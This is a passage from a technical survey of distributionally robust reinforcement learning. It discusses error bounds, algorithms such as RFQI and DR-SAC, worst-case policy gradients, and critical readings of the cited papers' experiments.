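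The order $\varepsilon^{-6}$ comes from the floor. The floor adds a bias proportional to $\ell$, so the learner has to lower $\ell$ in proportion to $\varepsilon$ to reach a total error of $\varepsilon$. The stage 1 noise then scales as $1/(\varepsilon^2\sqrt{N})$, and reducing it to $\varepsilon$ requires $N$ of order $\varepsilon^{-6}$. The same calculation for stage 2 gives $K$ of order $\varepsilon^{-4}$. Halving the error takes about 64 times the data, ignoring logarithms.

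Wang and Zou's tabular Q-learning with contamination sets needs only order $\varepsilon^{-2}$ samples, so halving the error takes four times the data. Their backup is linear in the nominal probabilities and needs no stage 1. The $\varepsilon^{-6}$ rate is only an upper bound from one proof for the chi-square algorithm, so the problem itself may need less data.

More data cannot remove the closure error $\mathcal{E}_Q$. It is the largest difference, over all the clipped functions $Q$ that the critic can represent, between the exact backup of $Q$ and the critic's clipped fit to that backup:

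$$\mathcal{E}_Q = \sup_Q \big\|\mathrm{Clip}(\Pi T Q) - TQ\big\|_\infty.$$

A critic that can represent the correct answer may still have a large closure error, because the supremum also covers wrong values that the algorithm may encounter before reaching it. In the two-state example, the correct answer is 0, which the critic represents exactly with $w = 0$. But if the frozen values are $-100$ in both states, the exact backup is $-99$ in both, and the fit gives state A a value of $-59.4$. The closure error is therefore 39.6, and its contribution to the bound approaches 3,960. The theorem applies at any discount factor, but its bound is uninformative here because clipping already keeps every value between $-100$ and 100.

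### The grid and pendulum experiments

Mandal and colleagues tested the algorithm on a small cliff-walking grid with $\gamma = 0.9$. The reward is $-0.01$ for each step, $-1$ for falling off the cliff, and $1$ for reaching the goal. The commanded move fails with probability 0.1 under the nominal model, and a chi-square radius of 0.1 allows failure rates up to about 0.195. Each run had 60 blocks, with 50,000 transitions for each stage, or six million in all. They compared the results with exact robust values from dynamic programming.

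The error in the learned values fell during training. The robust policies took a route further from the cliff, and their returns stayed close to those of the exact robust policy as the failure rate rose towards 0.195. The ordinary learner did better near the nominal failure rate. Because the critic stored a separate value for every state-action pair, all three approximation errors were zero. The experiment supports the analysis of sampling noise and the floor, but it does not test whether frozen targets keep a linear critic accurate when the projection matters.

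The pendulum experiment from the previous section used neural networks. Each run began with 150,000 steps of ordinary training with Double DQN, a standard deep Q-learning method. Training then split into one ordinary and two robust branches, each starting with a copy of the network and its stored data. Each branch ran for 30 blocks. In each block, it collected 3,000 new transitions and made 1,000 updates to $Q$ against a frozen copy. The robust branches also made 5,000 updates per block to the functions for $\tau$ and $u$.

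At reversal probabilities of 0 and 0.05, below the nominal 0.1, the branches differed little. The robust advantage grew as the probability rose from 0.1 to the edge of the uncertainty set at 0.25. Because all the branches started from the same trained controller, differences in early training can't explain this gain. But every branch used frozen targets, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen without them.

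### What carries over to neural networks

The recursion between blocks holds for any critic, including a neural network, that fits the exact robust backup of its frozen copy to within $e$ at every state-action pair. Clipping to the range of possible returns also works unchanged for these critics, as long as it is applied to the frozen values and not to individual one-transition estimates.

The bound on $e$ does not carry over to neural networks. The proof requires finitely many states, fixed features, a regression with a unique solution, concave optimisation of $\tau$ and $u$, and a behaviour policy that keeps visiting every state-action pair. A neural network's features change during training, its optimisation problems are not concave, and a low training loss does not bound the error at every state-action pair.

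The condition of Tamar and colleagues only partly carries over to neural critics. It makes the robust backup a contraction in the weighted norm for any critic, because it concerns only the dynamics and the data. But the functions a network can represent do not form a linear space, and the nearest representable functions to two similar targets can be further apart than the targets themselves. Even a very small uncertainty set therefore does not guarantee that a neural critic will converge.

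Many deep reinforcement learning programs move the target network a small fraction of the way towards the current network after every update, or copy the current network after a fixed number of steps whether or not the regression has converged. The analysis of frozen targets is only an analogy for these programs. Freezing the target, training until the loss on held-out transitions stops falling, and only then copying the network matches the analysis more closely. Comparing the new values with fresh estimates of the worst-case backup, especially in low-value states, gives a rough idea of $e$. If the values keep moving towards the clipping limits from block to block, clipping may be hiding a divergence, as it did in the two-state example.

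## Building a neural-network critic for the worst case

Robust fitted Q-iteration (RFQI) and distributionally robust soft actor-critic (DR-SAC) train a neural critic to estimate worst-case values by repeatedly fitting it to targets computed from an older copy of itself. Both algorithms are offline, meaning they learn from a fixed dataset of transitions and never act in the environment during training. RFQI handles total variation sets, and DR-SAC handles KL balls.

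### Robust fitted Q-iteration

Panaganti, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data*, assume a fail state, which gives no reward and which the agent can never leave. Their example is a robot that has collapsed and can't get up. If rewards are never negative, no state is worth less than the fail state, so the lowest value is 0 and the learner needn't search for it. With $v(s') = \max_{a'} f(s',a')$ for a critic $f$, the total variation backup is

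$$(Tf)(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \max_{\eta}\Big\{(1-\rho)\,\eta - \mathbb{E}_p\big[(\eta - v(s'))_+\big]\Big\}.$$

This is the total variation dual from section 2, rewritten with $\min(v,\eta) = \eta - (\eta - v)_+$. One network represents the critic and a second network $g(s,a)$ outputs the dual variable. Starting from $f_0 = 0$, each round has two regressions over the dataset:

1. Hold $f_k$ fixed and fit $g$ by minimising the average of $(g(s,a) - v_k(s'))_+ - (1-\rho)\,g(s,a)$.
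2. Hold $g$ fixed and fit $f_{k+1}$ by least squares to the targets $r + \gamma\big[(1-\rho)\,g(s,a) - (g(s,a) - v_k(s'))_+\big]$.

After the last round, the agent acts greedily on the critic.

The loss in step 1 is the standard loss for quantile regression, apart from a term that doesn't depend on $g$. The network therefore learns a threshold that the next state's value stays at or below with probability $1-\rho$. Suppose the next value is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10, and $\rho = 0.2$. The best $g$ is 8. The adversary moves the probability of the two best outcomes, 9 and 10, to the fail state, so the worst case is $(1 + 2 + \dots + 8)/10 = 3.6$, compared with a mean of 5.5.

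If $g$ is wrong by $x$, the expected target falls by at most $(1-\rho)x$ when $g$ is too low and by at most $\rho x$ when it is too high. At a radius of 0.1, underestimating the quantile can lower the expected target nine times as much as overestimating it by the same amount.

Panaganti and colleagues tested RFQI on CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, and on Hopper, averaging results over 20 seeded runs. On CartPole, they changed the force of the cart's motor or disturbed the actions. RFQI beat its ordinary counterpart, fitted Q-iteration (FQI), and roughly matched an online method that trains on several models from the uncertainty set. On Hopper, they varied the stiffness of the leg joints. RFQI's return stayed almost constant at first and then fell more slowly than FQI's.

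Because both simulators are deterministic, FQI with a discount factor of $\gamma(1-\rho)$ would compute the exact worst-case targets without a dual network (see section 2). Comparing RFQI with this version of FQI would show whether RFQI's gains come from a shorter horizon or from errors in the fitted $g$.

### Closure and coverage

Let $J(\pi)$ be the worst-case return of policy $\pi$, averaged over initial states. With probability at least $1-2\delta$, the policy after $K$ rounds satisfies

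$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_K) \le \frac{\gamma^K}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{\sqrt{C}\,\big(\sqrt{6\varepsilon_c} + \gamma\,\varepsilon_{\text{dual}}\big)}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{16}{\rho(1-\gamma)^3}\sqrt{\frac{18\,C\log(2|\mathcal{F}||\mathcal{G}|/\delta)}{N}}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of transitions, and $|\mathcal{F}|$ and $|\mathcal{G}|$ are again the numbers of candidate critics and dual functions. The first term comes from stopping after finitely many rounds, and the last from sampling noise.

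The middle term contains two approximation errors. The closure error $\varepsilon_c$ measures how far the robust backup of a candidate critic can be from the nearest candidate, in mean squared error over the data. This is less strict than the closure error in section 4, which takes the maximum over all state-action pairs. The other error, $\varepsilon_{\text{dual}}$, is the shortfall from restricting the dual functions, as in section 3.

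The constant $C$ measures coverage. For every policy, the share of time it spends at any state-action pair must be at most $\sqrt{C}$ times that pair's share of the data. If a policy spends 10% of its time on pairs that make up 0.1% of the data, $\sqrt{C}$ is at least 100. Both error terms are then at least 100 times larger than with $C = 1$. Offsetting this increase in the sampling term would take at least 10,000 times as much data.

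The bound describes how errors scale, but its numerical value is useless at realistic sample sizes. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\rho = 0.1$, perfect coverage ($C = 1$) and a logarithm of 10, the last term falls below 100, the highest possible return, only after about $5 \times 10^{14}$ transitions. This term also grows without limit as $\rho$ approaches 0, even though the problem then becomes ordinary offline learning. The likely cause is that the analysis lets $g$ range up to $2/(\rho(1-\gamma))$, although the best $g$ never needs to exceed the highest possible return, $1/(1-\gamma)$.

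RFQI's coverage condition concerns only the nominal dynamics. Liu, Wang and Xu (2024), in *Upper and Lower Bounds for Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as covering every policy under every model in the uncertainty set, but Panaganti and colleagues ask for less. The fail state makes the weaker condition sufficient. For any $\eta$, replacing $v$ with another value function $w$ changes $(\eta - v)_+$ by at most $|v - w|$, so the two worst cases satisfy

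$$|\sigma(v) - \sigma(w)| \le \mathbb{E}_p\big[\,|v(s') - w(s')|\,\big],$$

with the expectation under the nominal distribution. The adversary takes probability from the best outcomes and gives it to a state whose value the learner already knows, so no other state becomes more likely than it is in the nominal model.

The inequality fails for KL and chi-square balls. Suppose a critic overestimates the bad state in the running example by 1 and is right about the good one. Under the nominal model, the average error is 0.1. A KL ball of radius 0.05 raises the bad state's probability to about 0.21, so the backup is too high by about 0.21. After two such steps, the error has more than four times the weight it would have under the nominal model. For these sets, the data must cover the states that policies reach under the worst-case dynamics, and a dataset can meet RFQI's condition while containing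 too few of those states.

### An actor and a KL ball

RFQI has to find the highest-valued action in every next state, which is difficult when actions are continuous, such as motor torques. Actor-critic methods train a second network, the actor, to choose actions. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used method of this kind, adds a bonus for random behaviour to the reward, equal to a temperature $\alpha$ times the entropy of the policy. DR-SAC by Cui and colleagues puts the resulting soft value into the KL dual:

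$$(T^\pi Q)(s,a) = r + \gamma \sup_{\eta \ge 0}\Big\{-\eta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-V(s')/\eta}\big] - \eta\rho\Big\}, \qquad V(s') = \mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\big[Q(s',a') - \alpha\log\pi(a' \mid s')\big].$$

The adversary minimises the sum of the reward and the entropy bonus, so it may steer the agent toward states where the policy is nearly deterministic rather than states with lower rewards. The objective approaches the worst-case return only as the entropy weight $\alpha$ approaches 0.

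Cui and colleagues prove that repeating this backup converges for a fixed policy. They also prove that the exact policy update never lowers an action value, and that alternating the two steps leads to the optimal policy. The code runs a different procedure. At each gradient step it does the following:

1. Update a variational autoencoder, the generative network that stands in for the nominal model, on transitions from the dataset.
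2. Generate several next states for each state-action pair in the batch.
3. Fit the dual network $g$ to the generated states, as section 3 described.
4. Update a separate network for $V$, using the lowest of several critics' estimates of $Q$.
5. Update each critic towards the worst-case target.
6. Update the actor and the temperature.
7. Move the target networks a small fraction of the way towards the current ones.

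The separate $V$ network makes training less sensitive to the policy that collected the data. On one Pendulum dataset, ordinary SAC with this network reached a stable return of about $-150$. Without it, the return fluctuated and never rose above $-200$.

| In the theorem | In the code | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Finitely many actions | Continuous actions | No general bound on the entropy or the dual variable |
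| Best dual variable at every pair | One network after a few gradient steps | Targets too low |
| Known nominal distribution | An autoencoder that is still training | Targets too high or too low |
| Exact expectation inside the logarithm | Average over a few generated states | Targets too high on average |
| One exact action-value function | Minimum over two or five critics | Values too low where the critics disagree |
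| Full evaluation, then the best policy in every state | Small updates to all networks | No guarantee that the policy improves |

The proof, like SAC's own theory, needs a finite action set to bound the entropy bonus by $\alpha\log|\mathcal{A}|$, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. With continuous actions, a policy can concentrate so tightly around one action that its entropy falls without limit.

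Cui and colleagues provide a separate error bound for the learned model. It assumes that the generated and true next-state distributions are close in KL divergence and give positive probability to the same states. The bound contains the factor $e^{V_{\max}/\beta}$, where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible value and $\beta$ is at most 0.5. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards up to 1, the exponent is at least 200 and the factor at least $7 \times 10^{86}$. The bound therefore gives no practical assurance that a reasonably accurate autoencoder is accurate enough.

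Taking the minimum over critics protects against errors caused by scarce data. Independently trained critics tend to disagree where the dataset has few transitions, and using the lowest estimate keeps the actor from choosing an action merely because one critic overrates it. The KL ball protects against changes in the dynamics, so combining it with the minimum gives double pessimism.

The two kinds of caution reinforce each other. In the running example, if the minimum lowers the bad state's value from 0 to $-2$, the nominal mean falls by 0.2, but the worst case over a KL ball of radius 0.05 falls by 0.41. A DR-SAC critic's estimate can therefore be far below the true worst-case value, and one cannot tell from a low estimate alone which kind of caution caused it.

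### DR-SAC's results under perturbation

Cui and colleagues trained on five control tasks: Pendulum, Cartpole with continuous actions, LunarLander, Reacher and HalfCheetah. Each dataset had a million transitions from a trained policy that took random actions 30% or 50% of the time. To test the resulting policies, they changed lengths, damping or engine power, or added noise to observations or actions, and averaged the return over 50 episodes. Both DR-SAC and the SAC baseline used several critics, so taking the minimum over critics does not by itself explain the differences between the two methods.

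| Task and change | DR-SAC | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, engine power down 30% | 9.8 times SAC's return | SAC |
| LunarLander, engine power changed by 20% | 240 | All others below 180 |
| Pendulum, length changed by 20% | 35% better | SAC |
| HalfCheetah, back damping changed by up to 50% | Above 6,300 | SAC falls below 5,950 |
| Cartpole, observation noise of 0.2 or 0.3 | Over 75% better | SAC and DDPG, another actor-critic method |

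The 9.8-fold figure is the largest in the experiments and depends on a small denominator. DR-SAC scored 240 on the unperturbed LunarLander, so if it scored no more than that with weakened engines, SAC's return was at most about 24. The HalfCheetah gain is about 6%. Pendulum returns are negative, so the 35% presumably refers to a smaller total penalty.

The KL radius for each task was chosen by a grid search for the most robust agent, which favours DR-SAC if the search used the same perturbations as the final comparison. The chosen values were large; the Cartpole radius of 0.75 lets an adversary raise the probability of an outcome from 10% to 60%. The results are averaged over 50 episodes, which captures variation in a trained policy's returns but not variation between training runs.

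The generated next states may matter more than the KL ball, since an exact ball around a deterministic simulator has no effect. The autoencoder's latent dimensions are the random inputs that make its samples vary. Cui and colleagues tried 1 to 50 of them on Pendulum with a changed mass, and DR-SAC outperformed SAC only with 5 to 20.

The comparison with RFQI is weak. In Cartpole, LunarLander and Reacher, Cui and colleagues set RFQI's total variation radius to the same number as DR-SAC's KL radius, although the two aren't comparable. In Cartpole, a total variation radius of 0.75 amounts to a discount factor of about 0.25, or an effective horizon of 1.3 steps. RFQI still reached the maximum return of 500 there without perturbations. RFQI's code also departs from its theorem, because the code builds on a method that only considers actions close to those in the dataset.

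Cui and colleagues acknowledge that both FQI and RFQI perform poorly even in the unperturbed Pendulum and HalfCheetah tasks. They suspect that staying close to the dataset's actions hurts performance when many of those actions are random. Pendulum also violates RFQI's assumption that no state has negative value. Unless the code shifts the rewards, the best nonnegative $g$ is 0, so RFQI's target is the ordinary, non-robust one. The experiments therefore support DR-SAC's advantage over SAC better than its advantage over RFQI.

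### States that the nominal model never reaches

An online learner collects its own data by acting under the nominal dynamics, so it can look for informative states, but it may still be unable to learn a robust policy. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step in a room that it never leaves under the nominal dynamics. Outside the room is a pit, where it earns nothing. The pit has two levers, one that returns the agent to the room and one that leaves it in the pit.

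Let $\gamma = 0.9$ and let the total variation radius be 0.1. The adversary can then send the agent into the pit with probability 0.1 at every step. Starting from the room, a policy that always pulls the correct lever has a worst-case return of 9.1. One that always pulls the wrong lever gets 5.26, and one that tosses a coin at every visit gets 8.49. Training never reaches the pit, so the learner gets no data about the levers. However many episodes it has seen, any policy without memory must fall at least 0.61 short of 9.1 for one of the two possible lever arrangements.

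In 2024, Lu and colleagues proved a general result of this kind for support shift, which occurs when the worst-case dynamics reach states outside the nominal model's range. Liu and colleagues extended it to linear models. For some pair of problems with horizon $H$, every algorithm has an average loss of order $\rho H$ on at least one of them, no matter how many episodes it runs.

A fail state avoids this difficulty because its value doesn't depend on what the agent does there. A robot that can stand up after a fall violates this assumption, since its worst-case return depends on how well it stands up. A simulator that can start episodes with the robot on the floor, or a dataset that includes falls, would provide the missing data. KL and chi-square balls exclude unreachable states, but an online learner may still need many episodes to see rarely visited states.

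### An online guarantee for total variation

Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, give a guarantee for online learning without a coverage condition. Their algorithm keeps a set of candidate critics and repeats three steps:

1. Select the candidate that promises the highest return from the initial state, and follow its greedy policy for one episode.
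2. Fit a dual function for each candidate on all the data so far.
3. Discard the candidates whose squared error against their own worst-case targets is much larger than the best achievable error.

If the chosen critic promises too much, the policy it recommends tends to visit states where its error is visible. The number of times this can happen depends on the robust Bellman-eluder dimension. Let $\xi$ be a candidate's error, that is, the difference between its value and the robust backup of its values one step later. A new policy's distribution $\mu$ over state-action pairs is independent of earlier distributions $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_n$ at scale $\varepsilon$ if some candidate satisfies

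$$\big|\mathbb{E}_\mu[\xi]\big| > \varepsilon + \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \mathbb{E}_{\mu_i}[\xi]^2}.$$

The new distribution then exposes an error that the earlier ones largely hid. The dimension $d$ is essentially the length of the longest sequence in which each distribution is independent of those before it. Ghosh and colleagues assume exact closure, so the robust backup of every candidate critic is again a candidate. Over $K$ episodes, the total shortfall in worst-case return, called the regret, is then of order

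$$\sqrt{d\,H^2B^2K} + \varepsilon^{\text{dual}},$$

apart from logarithms. For total variation with fail states, $B$ is of order $H\min\{H, 1/\rho\}$. The bound doesn't depend directly on the number of states, and the average regret per episode falls as $1/\sqrt{K}$ if the dual functions are exact.

The second term looks too small. Ghosh and colleagues allow an error of $\varepsilon^{\text{dual}}$ in each backup, and there are $KH$ backups, so this part of the regret should grow like $KH\varepsilon^{\text{dual}}$. A dual network that is too small would then cause a loss in every episode that more training would not remove.

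The paper also states results for chi-square and KL sets, but only its total variation result is reliable. The proof bounds the worst-case regret by errors averaged under the nominal dynamics. The earlier inequality justifies this step for total variation with a fail state, but the step fails for a KL ball in the running example, where an average error of 0.1 became 0.21. The KL result as printed also implies that the learner needs fewer and fewer samples as the radius approaches 0, even though it would still have to solve the ordinary problem.

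Neural networks can't carry out the algorithm as written, because the first step searches over every remaining critic. The practical version for CartPole uses ordinary exploration and one dual network $g$. As printed, it trains $g$ to bring the term

$$D = (g - v(s'))_+ - (1-\rho)\,g$$

towards zero and then uses $r + \gamma(v(s') + D)$ as the target. At $g = 0$, $D$ vanishes and the target is the non-robust one, whatever the radius.

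Ghosh and colleagues trained this agent for 500 episodes with three seeds. When random actions replaced 20% to 50% of its choices, it earned roughly 30% to 60% more reward than a standard deep Q-learning agent. Under the same kind of disturbance, it also beat an exact tabular solver by up to 400% at the same radius. An approximation can't beat an exact solution on the objective they share, so either the test measures something else or the table is too coarse. If the pseudocode matches the experiments, the gains are not evidence for the total variation backup.

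### Linear models where closure holds exactly

Closure has to be assumed for neural critics, but some linear models satisfy it by construction. Suppose the nominal dynamics are a mixture of $d$ unknown distributions $\mu_i$, $P(\cdot \mid s,a) = \sum_i \phi_i(s,a)\,\mu_i(\cdot)$, with known nonnegative weights $\phi_i(s,a)$ that sum to one. For a fixed cap $\tau$ on the values, the expectation in the total variation dual is linear in $\phi$. But if every state-action pair has its own uncertainty ball, the best cap varies with $\phi$. The worst-case value is then a maximum of linear functions, which a linear critic generally can't represent.

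Liu and colleagues instead put a ball around each $\mu_i$, as in the r-rectangular sets of section 1. With a fail state, the backup is

$$r(s,a) + \sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i(s,a)\,\max_{\tau}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\mu_i}\big[\min(v,\tau)\big] - \rho\tau\Big\}.$$

With linear rewards, this is linear in $\phi$ for any $v$, and each time step requires solving only $d$ dual problems. The set is also less pessimistic. If $\mu_1$ always leads to a state worth 10 and $\mu_2$ to one worth 0, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give a worst case of 8.1 at a radius of 0.1, compared with 8.0 for a ball around the mixture.

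The We-DRIVE-U algorithm adds an exploration bonus to the fitted values and gives more weight to transitions whose next value has a low estimated variance. Variance matters because total variation robustness narrows the range of values to at most $\min\{1/\rho, H\}$. The adversary can send the agent to the fail state with probability $\rho$ at every step, so the benefit of a good starting state lasts about $1/\rho$ steps.

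| Result | Order of the average loss after $K$ episodes | $d=10$, $H=100$, $\rho=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier algorithm, DR-LSVI-UCB | $d^2H^2/\sqrt{K}$ | $1{,}000{,}000/\sqrt{K}$ |
| Ghosh and colleagues, linear case | $dH^2\min\{1/\rho,H\}/\sqrt{K}$ | $1{,}000{,}000/\sqrt{K}$ |
| We-DRIVE-U | $dH\min\{1/\rho,H\}/\sqrt{K}$ | $10{,}000/\sqrt{K}$ |
| Lower bound for any algorithm | $d\sqrt{H}\min\{1/\rho,H\}/\sqrt{K}$ | $1{,}000/\sqrt{K}$ |

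The table omits constants and logarithms. Liu, Wang and Xu (2026) emphasise in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* that the lower bound depends on $\rho$. With a larger radius, learning can take fewer episodes than in the ordinary problem, but the agent then learns a more short-sighted objective.

The full bound for We-DRIVE-U also contains a term of order $d^{15}H^{13}/K$. For the values in the table, this term becomes smaller than the main term only after about $10^{74}$ episodes. The near-optimal rate is therefore asymptotic, and the proof gives little information about realistic training runs.

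We-DRIVE-U's rate also assumes that, under the nominal dynamics, every policy gathers data about all $d$ features at every time step. This excludes tasks where the agent must follow a particular sequence of actions to reach an informative state. Ghosh and colleagues don't need this condition, but their bound has an extra factor of $H$ and their algorithm requires the search over critics.

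## Improving the policy with robust gradients

A critic estimates how well a policy does under the worst dynamics, but improving a neural-network policy also requires a direction for changing its weights. Policy-gradient methods take small steps in the direction that raises the return fastest. A robust version steps in the direction that raises the worst-case return fastest, and finding that direction requires data from dynamics that the learner has never sampled.

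### The gradient of a worst-case return

Let $\theta$ be the policy's weights. For one fixed model $P$, the ordinary policy gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta R(\pi_\theta, P) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \sum_s d_P(s) \sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, Q_P(s,a),$$

where $d_P(s)$ is the discounted share of time that the agent spends in state $s$. Raising the probability of an action changes the return in proportion to the action's value and to how often the agent visits the state.

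The worst-case return is $J(\theta) = \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} R(\pi_\theta, P)$. Suppose that $P^*$ is the only worst model for $\theta$, and let $P_h$ be a worst model after the weights change to $\theta + h$. Since no model gives a policy a lower return than its own worst model does,

$$R(\pi_{\theta+h}, P_h) - R(\pi_\theta, P_h) \;\le\; J(\theta+h) - J(\theta) \;\le\; R(\pi_{\theta+h}, P^*) - R(\pi_\theta, P^*).$$

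For small $h$, the left side is $h$ times the ordinary gradient under $P_h$, and the right side is $h$ times the ordinary gradient under $P^*$. As $h$ shrinks, $P_h$ approaches $P^*$, so the two gradients converge. The gradient of the worst-case return is therefore the ordinary policy gradient under $P^*$, a result known as Danskin's theorem. The worst model shifts when the policy changes, but this has no first-order effect on the return.

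Ignoring this shift is harmless by Danskin's theorem, although *Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, by Wang and Zou, criticizes an earlier method by Russel and colleagues for doing so. Wang and Zou also point out the damaging error, which is that the earlier formula uses ordinary action values instead of robust ones.

### Ties between worst models

The derivation fails when several models give the same worst-case return. Suppose a policy takes the first of two actions with probability $x$, and its return is $10x$ under one model and $10(1-x)$ under the other. The worst-case return peaks at $x = 0.5$, where both models give 5. At that point, the gradients of the two returns are $10$ and $-10$, and a step along either one lowers the worst-case return.

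Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* that any weighted average of the tied models' gradients can replace the gradient at such a point. Here, that allows every slope from $-10$ to $10$, including 0. Most of this literature minimises a worst-case cost, for which these slopes are called subgradients. To first order, a line with such a slope touches the cost at the tie and stays below it nearby. For returns, the slopes are called supergradients.

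Ties are rare among randomly chosen weights, and Wang and Zou prove that the worst-case return under contamination is differentiable almost everywhere. But training tends to move the policy towards ties, because several models often tie for the lowest return under the best policy. With a constant step size, the policy jumps back and forth across the peak, so convergence proofs for subgradient methods use small or shrinking steps.

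### States from dynamics that produced no data

The formula requires the state distribution under $P^*$, but the data come from the nominal model. This mismatch can reverse the gradient's direction. Suppose a network chooses a careful action with the same probability in both next states of the running example. The careful action lowers the return by 1 in the state worth 10 and raises it by 5 in the state worth 0. In the nominal data, the state worth 0 makes up 10% of visits, so the average effect is $0.9 \times (-1) + 0.1 \times 5 = -0.4$ and the network becomes less careful. Under the worst dynamics in a KL ball of radius 0.05, that state makes up 20.7% of visits and the average effect is $+0.24$, so the correct gradient would make the network more careful.

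A policy stored in a table avoids this reversal because each state has its own entries, and the state distribution only changes the size of their steps. In a neural network, states share weights, so the distribution also affects how each update trades off one state against another. Offline actor-critic methods such as DR-SAC combine robust action values with states from the dataset, so their updates point in a different direction from the true robust gradient.

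The dual formulas supply the missing probabilities. By Danskin's theorem again, the slope of the worst-case value $\sigma(v)$ with respect to $v(s')$ is the probability of $s'$ under the worst dynamics. For the KL ball, differentiating the dual at the best $\eta$ gives the reweighting from section 2:

$$q^*(s') = p(s')\,\frac{e^{-v(s')/\eta}}{\mathbb{E}_p[e^{-v/\eta}]}.$$

In the example, $\eta \approx 11.7$, so the state worth 0 gets a weight of 2.07 and the state worth 10 gets a weight of 0.88.

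| Set and radius | What the worst dynamics do with a nominal next state | Probability of the bad state |
|---|---|---|
| R-contamination, 0.1 | Replace it with the lowest-valued state, with probability $R$ | 0.190 |
| Total variation, 0.1 | Replace the best outcomes, up to probability $\rho$, with the lowest-valued state | 0.200 |
| Chi-square, 0.1 | Multiply its probability by $c\,(\tau - v)_+ / \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_p[(\tau-v)_+^2]}$ | 0.195 |
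| KL, 0.05 | Multiply its probability by $e^{-v/\eta} / \mathbb{E}_p[e^{-v/\eta}]$ | 0.207 |
| Wasserstein-1, 0.1, states one unit apart | Move it to the state $y$ with the lowest $v(y) + \eta\,\lVert s'-y\rVert$ | 0.200 |

A learner with only nominal trajectories can multiply these weights along each trajectory, but the products soon vary too much to be useful. If every step has the example's KL risk, the mean squared weight grows by a factor of 1.127 per step and reaches about 386 after 50 steps. At that length, a thousand nominal trajectories provide roughly as much information as two or three from the worst dynamics.

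### Resampling next states to imitate the worst model

If the simulator can be reset, the learner can avoid the weights. For the current state and action, it draws $m$ next states, picks one with probability proportional to $e^{-v/\eta}$, and continues the episode from there. An ordinary algorithm such as PPO or SAC can train without modification on these trajectories. Gadot, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed this method in *Bring Your Own (Non-Robust) Algorithm to Solve Robust MDPs by Estimating the Worst Kernel* and tested it on tasks from Cartpole to the simulated robots of the DeepMind Control Suite.

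Resampling gives too mild an approximation when the number of draws $m$ is small. In the example, the agent lands in the bad state with probability 0.136 for $m = 2$, 0.165 for $m = 4$ and 0.188 for $m = 10$, all below the correct 0.207. Like the KL ball, resampling has no effect in a deterministic simulator.

Keeping $\eta$ fixed also changes the objective. If the good state in the example had a value of 100 instead of 10, the same $\eta$ would raise the probability of the bad outcome to 0.998, which corresponds to a KL radius of about 2.3 instead of 0.05. A fixed $\eta$ penalizes the adversary in proportion to the divergence but doesn't limit the divergence, so the agent trains for much larger changes in transition probabilities where the values of the possible next states differ more. To keep the radius fixed, the learner has to fit $\eta$ for each state-action pair, as in section 3.

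### Closed-form gradients for contamination sets and norm balls

For R-contamination, Wang and Zou derive a gradient that needs only nominal transitions. In terms of rewards, it is

$$\nabla J = \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-R)} \sum_s \Big[ d_0(s) + \frac{\gamma R}{1-\gamma}\, d_{\text{low}}(s) \Big] \sum_a \nabla \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, Q(s,a).$$

Here $Q$ is the robust action value, and $d_0$ and $d_{\text{low}}$ are discounted state visitation distributions under the nominal dynamics, with discount factor $\gamma(1-R)$. Episodes begin in the usual starting states for $d_0$ and in the state with the lowest value for $d_{\text{low}}$. Because the adversary keeps sending the agent to the lowest-valued state, episodes from there account for 91% of the total weight when $\gamma = 0.99$ and $R = 0.1$.

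As section 2 showed, the optimal policy for this uncertainty set on a continuing task is the one that is optimal for a shorter horizon. The extra weight on the lowest-valued state doesn't change that policy, but a network too small to represent it gives up accuracy elsewhere to do well near that state. The learner must also be able to start episodes in that state. The gradient can change abruptly when a different state becomes the lowest-valued.

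Wang and Zou prove that their method reaches the best worst-case return with probability one. The proof assumes exact gradients, a policy stored in a table, suitably decreasing step sizes and training episodes that can start in any state. A smoothed version needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-3}$ steps to come within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum. They also extend the method to an actor-critic algorithm that learns from samples and can use any differentiable policy, but their proof that it finds the optimum covers only the tabular case.

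In *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Kumar and colleagues found a similar structure for balls defined by a norm on the transition probabilities. If the radius $\beta$ is small enough that no probability turns negative, the worst dynamics subtract $\beta k(s')$ from the nominal probability of every next state $s'$. The vector $k$ is positive at high-valued states and negative at low-valued ones. It does not depend on the agent's current state, so the transition matrix changes by a rank-one term, and a standard matrix identity gives the new state distribution without a search. For the Euclidean norm and the example's two states, $k$ is $-0.707$ in the bad state and $0.707$ in the good one, so a radius of 0.15 raises the bad outcome's probability from 0.1 to 0.206.

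With an s-rectangular Euclidean ball, the adversary splits one budget among all the actions in a state, and the robust penalty is proportional to $\sqrt{\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)^2}$. With two actions, this factor is 1 if the policy always picks the same one and 0.71 if it picks each with equal probability, so the gradient pushes the policy towards randomising. But the shared vector $k$ is hard to justify for a robot, because it lets every step lead to the same low-valued states, including ones the robot cannot physically reach in that step.

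### The double loop and its corrected guarantee

Other sets require a search for the worst model. *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee*, by Wang, Ho and Petrik, uses two nested loops. At step $t$, the inner loop finds a model whose return is within $\epsilon_t$ of the worst, and the outer loop takes one gradient step on the policy under that model. The early searches can be rough because the tolerance tightens at every step, with $\epsilon_{t+1} \le \gamma \epsilon_t$.

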